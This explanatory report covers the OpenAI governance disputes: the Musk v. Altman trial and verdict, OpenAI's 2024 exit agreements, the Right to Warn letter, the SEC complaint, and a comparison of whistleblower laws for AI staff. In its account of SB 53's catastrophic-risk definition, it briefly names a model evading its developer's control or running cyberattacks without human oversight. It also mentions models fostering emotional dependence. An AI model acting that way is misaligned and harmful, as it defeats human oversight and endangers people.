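Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and had never testified as an expert before. OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to assess a board's duties. Jackson's main point to the jury was that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job. In his view, the board had given up significant value in the 2023 deal with Microsoft and the 2025 restructuring without properly evaluating what the nonprofit got in return.

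OpenAI called its own experts. According to KTVU, Daniel Hemel of New York University testified that large nonprofits normally have for-profit affiliates, and John Coates of Harvard said that OpenAI's nonprofit had benefited from creating one. This testimony responded to Musk's complaint about the company's structure but did not address what a board should do about a chief executive who misleads it.

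### Why the verdict did not settle the question

In early May 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whether they believed Altman.

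A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, here two or three years depending on the claim. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit arm for a long time, and had waited to sue until OpenAI was a serious competitor to xAI. Because the jurors accepted that the deadline had passed, they did not need to consider whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Their verdict may reflect what they thought of Musk's account of when he learned of the plans, but it does not show whether they believed Murati or Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

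The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Even a verdict for Musk would not have decided whether Altman had been candid with his directors, because the jury was considering claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Those claims concern what OpenAI did with its charitable assets and who profited. Altman's dealings with the old board were presented as supporting evidence. Jurors could have found that he misled the directors and still rejected Musk's claims, or accepted the claims without forming a view on his dismissal.

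A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give deposition transcripts from the case to the plaintiffs in separate copyright lawsuits, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. Tech Brew reported that allegations aired at the trial had prompted an inquiry by the House Oversight Committee, and that Republican attorneys general wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to review Altman's investments. Such a review could examine the conflicts of interest that Molo raised, but it would be unlikely to cover what Altman told Murati about a safety review in 2023.

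## Exit agreements and the open letters of former staff, 2024–2025

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. A court can make former employees testify whatever they have promised their old company, and Sutskever and Murati answered questions about Altman under court order, but most people who leave an AI company never receive such an order.

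### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI's staff receive much of their pay as equity, which they held in 2024 as units in a holding company. The units vest over time, which normally means that an employee who has worked long enough owns them for good. But OpenAI's grant agreements required anyone who left to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep vested units, as OpenAI (2024) reminded people in its separation letter. In two cases that the news site Vox examined, the exit papers expired after seven days, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

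A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue. The one OpenAI supplied included that promise and several others:

- The leaver would make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its managers or its investors in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The term had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- She would keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family.
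- If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back her units and recover its legal costs.
- Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers.

In return she kept the units she had already earned and got nothing else. Companies often offer severance pay for this kind of silence, and employees can refuse it without losing anything they had already earned. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox, in a remark quoted by Business Insider, that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

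A judge or arbitrator might have refused to enforce the non-disparagement term. When they joined, staff had agreed to sign a release of claims, and OpenAI offered nothing new in return for promises beyond that release. But anyone who challenged the term risked losing their equity and perhaps having to pay OpenAI's legal fees.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and resigned in the spring of 2024, after losing confidence that the company's leaders would handle AGI responsibly. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, which he publicly estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

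Signing would have let him keep the $2 million but barred him from criticising OpenAI for the rest of his life. He refused, knowing he could lose all of the money. This left him free to give opinions and discuss facts that were already public, but the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still barred him from describing what he had seen inside the company.

A non-disparagement agreement silences even people who hold no secrets. Suppose a former OpenAI engineer reads in a newspaper that the company has shortened its safety tests, and she posts online that this is reckless. She has revealed nothing confidential, but the post is arguably derogatory, and OpenAI could argue that she meant it to hurt the company's reputation. Former insiders could therefore praise OpenAI in public without risk, but they might lose millions of dollars if they criticized it.

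The secrecy term in the exit agreements barred former employees from saying they had signed one. When a former employee declined to comment, a reporter could not tell whether she had no complaints or was forbidden to voice them.

Few people would have refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, because the person who refused would bear the whole loss, while each member of the public would gain only a little from one more honest critic. Those who signed also had more to lose by speaking out later, as OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $300 billion in April 2025. A signer who spoke out a year after leaving could have lost units worth roughly three times as much as when they left.

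### The disclosure of May 2024

Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024, along with Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future AI systems. Days later, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the company's exit terms. She wrote that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign the exit agreement or later broke it, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

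Altman replied on X on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation" in the exit papers and said it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Four days later Vox published leaked company documents. Altman had signed one of them, dated April 10, 2023, which set up the company that held the staff's equity. Gizmodo concluded that the leak suggested he did know of OpenAI's power over vested equity. His signature shows that he'd had the chance to learn of it 13 months earlier, but not that he read the clause or knew the company was using it to get signatures from people who resigned. Chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers hand them, but it would be strange for him to have missed a policy that threatened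 most of a leaver's pay.

Altman's statement that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units may well be true, but it matters less than it seems because the company didn't need to cancel any as long as people believed it might.

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the contract. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported.

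OpenAI also promised to drop the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers. According to the statement that Quartz published, it would release former employees from the term "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A term is mutual if the company has also agreed not to criticise the leaver, and senior people are more likely to negotiate one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

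Outsiders could not easily check how many people OpenAI had released from non-disparagement agreements, because anyone still bound could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon afterwards, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to a practice among technology companies, which publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order and delete it if they receive one they are forbidden to mention. Similarly, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI could say so, and readers could infer that those who stayed silent might still be bound.

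Kokotajlo kept his equity. His refusal cost him nothing in the end, though he had no way of knowing that when he made it.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in an online discussion that some of the company's severance agreements had contained them. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

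For two months after OpenAI's board announced its whistleblower hotline, the company still used exit papers to threaten people who criticised it after they left. That overlap reflects badly on the reforms that followed its governance crisis.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Time reported that 11 of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

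The signers argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to tell anyone. As long as governments cannot oversee the companies effectively, they said, current and former employees are among the few people who can. But confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared came from legal activity.

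If a company had cut the safety tests on a new model from six months to one week in 2024, an employee who reported it would usually have had no legal violation to report, because no US law required the tests. The company might have been free to dismiss her for reporting it. If the company had told its investors that it ran the full six months of tests, she could have complained of securities fraud and had legal protection. How dangerous the model was would hardly have affected her protection.

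The signers asked companies to accept four principles:

- No company would make or enforce an agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay.
- Current and former staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Companies would let staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
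- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for the companies. The signers conceded that staff should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. They did not settle who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee who sees only part of a project could misjudge it and publish details that help a rival or a criminal. But if the company decides, it can always declare its own process adequate. The independent organisation in the second principle could perhaps settle such disputes, if the companies gave it enough information.

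OpenAI answered that it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its hotline. Google declined to comment to The New York Times, which first reported the story.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for giving few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or explain what safe development would look like in practice.

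The second complaint is fair, because nothing stopped the signers from describing good safety practice. The lack of inside detail has a simpler explanation, as Platformer acknowledged, because OpenAI had released many former employees from their promise not to criticise it but not from their duty to keep its secrets. They could call the company reckless but could not publish the evidence. Later testimony also supports Kokotajlo's one specific complaint, which seems to be about the test of GPT-4 in India. McCauley confirmed under oath that the test had gone out without a review by the joint safety panel.

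No company publicly adopted all four principles as written. The letter had more effect on politicians, who took up its point about legal but dangerous conduct when they drafted whistleblower bills for AI.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

A month after the open letter, one or more anonymous whistleblowers reported OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's rules against silencing whistleblowers also apply to private companies. Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In its first such case, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000, although it knew of no employee whom the company's wording had stopped from reporting a violation.

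The whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair on July 1, 2024, and The Washington Post obtained the letter from someone in Congress. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. The complaint itself is confidential and may rely on other versions of the agreements, but readers can compare the allegations with the 2024 release.

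| Alleged violation | Terms of the 2024 release |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC | An exception for rights that nobody can sign away, with no mention of the SEC; a separate paragraph lets leavers give information to federal investigations |
| Staff needed consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | Leavers needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any; the same separate paragraph applies |
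| Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law | Leavers had to keep the terms secret for life, unless the law required them to disclose them |
| Staff had to give up rewards meant for whistleblowers | Leavers gave up any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf |

The paragraph on federal investigations weakens the first two allegations, at least for this version. But it comes nine paragraphs before the ban on disparagement, and a worried employee without a lawyer might not have connected the two. The fourth allegation looks stronger. In large cases the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, because Congress wanted to make reporting worth the risk. OpenAI could still argue that the SEC brings such cases for the public, not on the whistleblower's behalf, and that the waiver therefore never covered these rewards.

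The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company tell all past and current staff about their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

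Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) also took up the complaint, writing to Altman on August 1 and citing the open letter as well. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had granted it. Even one such request would suggest that staff believed they needed permission. Grassley was then the senior member of the minority party on his committee, so he could not compel OpenAI to answer.

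The complaint to the SEC has led to no publicly known finding or fine. The SEC seldom confirms its investigations, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it, or never opened a case. OpenAI had changed its standard exit papers five weeks before the lawyers' letter, under pressure from the press and its own staff.

### Twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit

In 2025 former staff turned their attention to OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. On April 11, twelve of them asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's lawsuit. Such briefs let outsiders offer a judge arguments that may help decide a case. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request. All twelve gave their names, and four of them, including Kokotajlo, had also signed the 2024 letter by name.

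Former OpenAI employees argued that removing the nonprofit from control would break the trust of employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). Former staff were well placed to describe this because they knew what OpenAI had told them when it was hiring and could say so without risking their jobs. Current staff knew more about what the company was doing in 2025, but they would have been opposing the plans of the people who set their pay.

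One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov wrote that OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles that puts humanity's interests first, had been "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI did not comment directly on these claims but said that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

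Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is a reason for some caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The document Altman signed in 2023 is consistent with Markov's accusation, though it doesn't prove that Altman lied.

A few weeks later the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused the request. She was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally valid if the facts he alleged were true, so facts from other people were not relevant. She wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues. Courts normally hear facts from witnesses whom the other side can question, and nobody had questioned these twelve. The brief had no effect on the ruling, but it made Markov's accusation public a year before Altman testified.

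### The letter to the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could take evidence from anyone and had power over the OpenAI restructuring that the former employees wanted to stop. In a letter dated April 17, 2025, more than 30 people and organisations asked them to block it. Not for Private Gain (2025) lists ten former OpenAI employees among the signers, though Fortune counted nine. Seven of the ten had left in 2024, so their knowledge of the company was fairly recent. Other signers included law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

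OpenAI had justified its plan mainly by the need to compete for money and staff. The signers replied that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that winning a race served that purpose only if OpenAI was a safer winner than its rivals. They doubted that it was, citing, among other things, reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's pressure on departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. They argued that the nonprofit's control set OpenAI apart from its rivals, and that the plan would remove it.

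They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They gave the attorneys general questions to ask. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and September 2024.

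The group also delivered the letter to OpenAI's board. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, warned in a statement carried by NBC DFW that the company's future technology "could get us all killed".

On May 5, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Charities, labour groups and Musk had also pressed for this, so nobody can say how much the former employees' letter influenced the decision.

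The group's second letter that month probably had a more traceable effect. OpenAI had not explained what "control" would mean. Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a nonprofit with the power to replace the company's directors could still fail to protect the mission, because the new directors would have the same duty to balance it against profit and might make the same choice. The group asked for the mission's priority to be written into the company's founding document.

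OpenAI's lawyers meanwhile assured California's attorney general that the charitable mission "has remained its North Star" (OpenAI, 2025). In October the attorneys general required the company's founding document to put the mission first on safety and security matters, though not on others such as lobbying. They also made the company adopt the charter that Markov had called a smoke screen. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first.

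Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The group regretted that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern any AGI the company builds. It also warned that the company's promise to help a rival is not legally binding, because it is in the charter rather than the founding document.

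## Whistleblower law for AI company staff, 2025–2026

The Right to Warn letter complained in 2024 that whistleblower law protected reports of illegal conduct, when much of what worried its signers at AI companies was legal. Lawmakers have since partly addressed this complaint. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU began to protect people who report breaches of its AI Act that August. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before the US Senate since May 2025.

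Private-sector employees in the United States have no general federal protection when they report wrongdoing. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, explains that Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. It has passed none for AI. Staff therefore depend on state law, court decisions about wrongful dismissal, and securities law if their company has misled investors.

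### The parts of a whistleblower statute

A whistleblower statute forbids retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for raising a concern. It applies only to a protected disclosure, and lawmakers have to settle six things about it:

- **Who has protection.** Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors and people who have left.
- **What they may disclose.** The narrowest laws cover violations of law, and broader ones also cover serious dangers.
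- **Whom they may tell.** Most laws list government agencies and managers, and few include journalists.
- **How sure they must be.** The usual test is a reasonable belief, so a careful employee keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong.
- **What they can win.** A court might give them their job back, money, or only their legal costs.
- **Whether a contract can take the protection away.** If it can, a company can defeat the law with a confidentiality agreement.

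| | California section 1102.5 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | Frontier developers' staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
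| What | Violations of law | Dangers from a "catastrophic risk"; violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of federal law; poor responses to a serious danger; security lapses |
| To whom | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, police, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
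| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy | Up to $10,000 per violation, legal fees, other remedies | Court orders, legal fees | Compensation under national law | Job back, double back pay, damages |
| Contracts | Bans policies that block reports | Bans contracts that block reports | No waiver | No waiver, even through an arbitration clause |

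### California's two laws

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the law their staff are most likely to need is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking any federal, state or local law, but it does not cover dangers that are legal (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024).

SB 53 made the older law, section 1102.5, more useful to AI company staff by placing new legal duties on their employers. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and it must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. If a company commits in its framework to six months of safety tests and runs only one week, an employee now has a violation to report, which was usually not the case in 2024. *Frontier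 AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff by two members of the testing organisation METR, confirms that any California-based employee can report such a breach under section 1102.5.

SB 53 has a separate whistleblower chapter for dangers that break no rule, but it protects far fewer people. It covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law. Safety testers clearly qualify. Engineers who guard a model against theft probably do too, because a theft that causes injury or damage is one of the listed incidents. The employer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but the danger can come from one of its smaller models.

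She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

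- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. LawAI cites a model that gives excellent guidance on conventional explosives. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the federal bill, points to models that encourage emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes. Such a model could harm thousands of people one at a time without causing the single incident the law requires.

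Under SB 53, covered staff may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who have the authority to investigate. The list excludes journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. Communication with METR was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and share its reports with directors every quarter. Executives and directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

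Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This matters because companies nearly always give another reason. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would put most of the burden of proof on the company in a dispute like this, but concerns about child safety would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

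A judge can also order a company to stop or undo retaliation while a case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The chapter lacks an explicit right to compensation for lost pay or distress, a gap that the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg criticize in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to companies that break its transparency rules, not to retaliation. An employee can still use remedies from other laws, such as a claim for wrongful dismissal, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will accept such a claim.

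Section 1102.5 bans a "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting a violation. SB 53 adds contracts to that list, but only for the staff it covers, so an engineer outside the safety team must still rely on a court to strike down a confidentiality agreement.

### The European rules

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Kodama and Chen write that enforceable protection starts in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Each member state implements the Directive through its own law, so the details vary by country.

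The Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, which helps employees who report that their company is using a loophole. If an employer punishes someone after they report a breach, it has to prove that it had another reason.

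She can also go public and keep her protection if she reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Neither California law has a similar provision.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In it, they promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most powerful models), if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The promise applies even if no law has been broken. But the companies made it to regulators, so a dismissed employee probably could not sue to enforce it.

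The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Users can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. For about the first nine months, the Directive did not yet protect people who used the tool for reports about the AI Act. A researcher in California can also use it, but the Directive still probably won't protect her if her employer finds out, and SB 53 does not include foreign regulators in its list of recipients.

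### The federal bill, its rivals and New York

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues, would apply to any employer, not just frontier developers. It would protect a worker who reports one of three things:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
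- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to count. Federal employees have for decades been protected when they report substantial and specific dangers, so judges would have earlier cases to guide them. A worker could report to a regulator, the police, any member of Congress, or someone with the power to act inside the company. If the company retaliated, the worker would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days.

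The bill is still not law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues thought gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December. Another bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. But it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

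Later bills have moved away from overriding state laws. In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft developed from the plan in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

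These three bills would indirectly help staff in California, whatever whistleblower terms Congress writes into them, because each would create a federal system for evaluating advanced models. A company that broke the system's rules would be violating federal law, and any of its California employees could report that under section 1102.5.

New York already protects people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the state broadened in 2022, covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, though LawAI notes that Illinois has a similar rule for employees. New York's general employment law therefore lets staff report a wider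 range of dangers than California's AI law does for safety staff. New York's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Staff will be able to report breaches of it under section 740, such as a company's failure to report a serious incident within 72 hours.

### One danger and four people

Suppose a safety tester at a frontier developer in San Francisco finds that a model about to be released can easily give users expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards that she thinks anyone could get around. It describes the test results accurately in public and follows its own published framework, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive, so it breaks no American rule. She writes to California's attorney general, and the company dismisses her.

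Section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she has no violation to report. It would have protected her if she had reasonably but wrongly believed that the company was ignoring its framework. The wording of a report can matter as much as the danger it describes, which is one reason Kodama and Chen advise staff to see a lawyer first. SB 53 does protect her, because her job is to assess this kind of risk, a biological weapon could kill more than 50 people, and the law covers reports to the attorney general.

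The federal bill would probably protect her too, but the company would argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response. If she worked under a French contract, she would have a good case under EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model with such weak safeguards could breach the Act.

Her protection in California depends heavily on her job. The table shows what would happen if someone else found the same danger and made the same report. The EU column assumes the person works in Europe and reports to the authorities there.

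| Who reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU law | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Employee in sales | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Independent contractor | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | Probably | Only against her own employer |

SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not cover a sales employee who sees test results in an internal demonstration. She has the same evidence as the person who ran the test, but assessing risk is not her responsibility.

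A contractor who does the same work as an employed tester may not have the same legal protection. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes lawmakers made to SB 53 before passing it. Section 1102.5 covers employees, defined as "any person employed by an employer" in the text reproduced in CSU Dominguez Hills' *whistleblower protection act*. That normally excludes self-employed people. Workers supplied by a staffing agency are better off because section 1102.5 also binds the business that uses them, but only when they report a violation of law.

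The outside evaluator works for a nonprofit that tests the model under an agreement with the developer. The federal bill would stop the nonprofit from dismissing her for her report. But because she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, the developer could still retaliate by ending the nonprofit's access to its models, which would threaten her job and her colleagues' jobs. The EU Directive addresses this by also protecting organisations connected with the person who reports. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so more Americans may soon be in the evaluator's position.

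### How wide the protection should be

The idea of protecting AI whistleblowers has met little opposition. Anthropic supported SB 53, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) found no substantial industry pushback against the federal bill in its first weeks. People disagree mainly about how many workers and disclosures to cover.

Supporters of broad protection argue that governments have few other ways to learn what happens inside AI companies. The people who build a model are often the only ones who can recognise its risks. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, even though regulators already understood the industry well. Narrow definitions also discourage people the law covers from reporting. Before reporting under SB 53, an employee has to judge whether a danger might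 kill or injure 50 people or only 30, and may decide to say nothing.

Companies worry about losing trade secrets. LawAI observes that if a law protected every disclosure, a competitor could hire one well-placed employee and obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Public warnings about a dangerous capability could also help criminals reproduce it.

These reasons justify limiting who receives a report more than limiting who can make one. A contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general gives competitors nothing. SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing them on. Excluding contractors therefore kept few secrets safe, while removing whistleblower protections from people who may test the models every day.

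Current trade secret law can also be used against an employee who reports responsibly. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity if she discloses a secret to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The tester in the example suspected no violation, so if her letter contained technical details, the company could threaten to sue her for revealing them, even though SB 53 forbids it to fire her. The federal bill may allow the same threat, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure.

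Companies also fear broad laws because they invite weak claims. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report first. The best-known figures on failed claims come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it were dismissed. But many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, which officials thought the law did not cover, so the figures are better evidence of narrow drafting than of false alarms.

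In July 2026, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed a set of amendments on behalf of two nonprofits that study AI risk and support whistleblowers. They would make the federal bill considerably broader:

- It would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include outside evaluators.
- It would cover violations of state AI laws and drop the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that reporting a danger would be enough.
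- It would ban agreements that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them. The SEC's rule against silencing whistleblowers already works this way.
- Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- Employers could not use a worker's visa against her.
- Companies that retaliated could face fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and individuals could go to prison.
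- Staff could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

Gitau and colleagues argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The problem may be smaller than they suggest, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the words would still let the company's lawyers argue for months, and the law for federal employees works without them.

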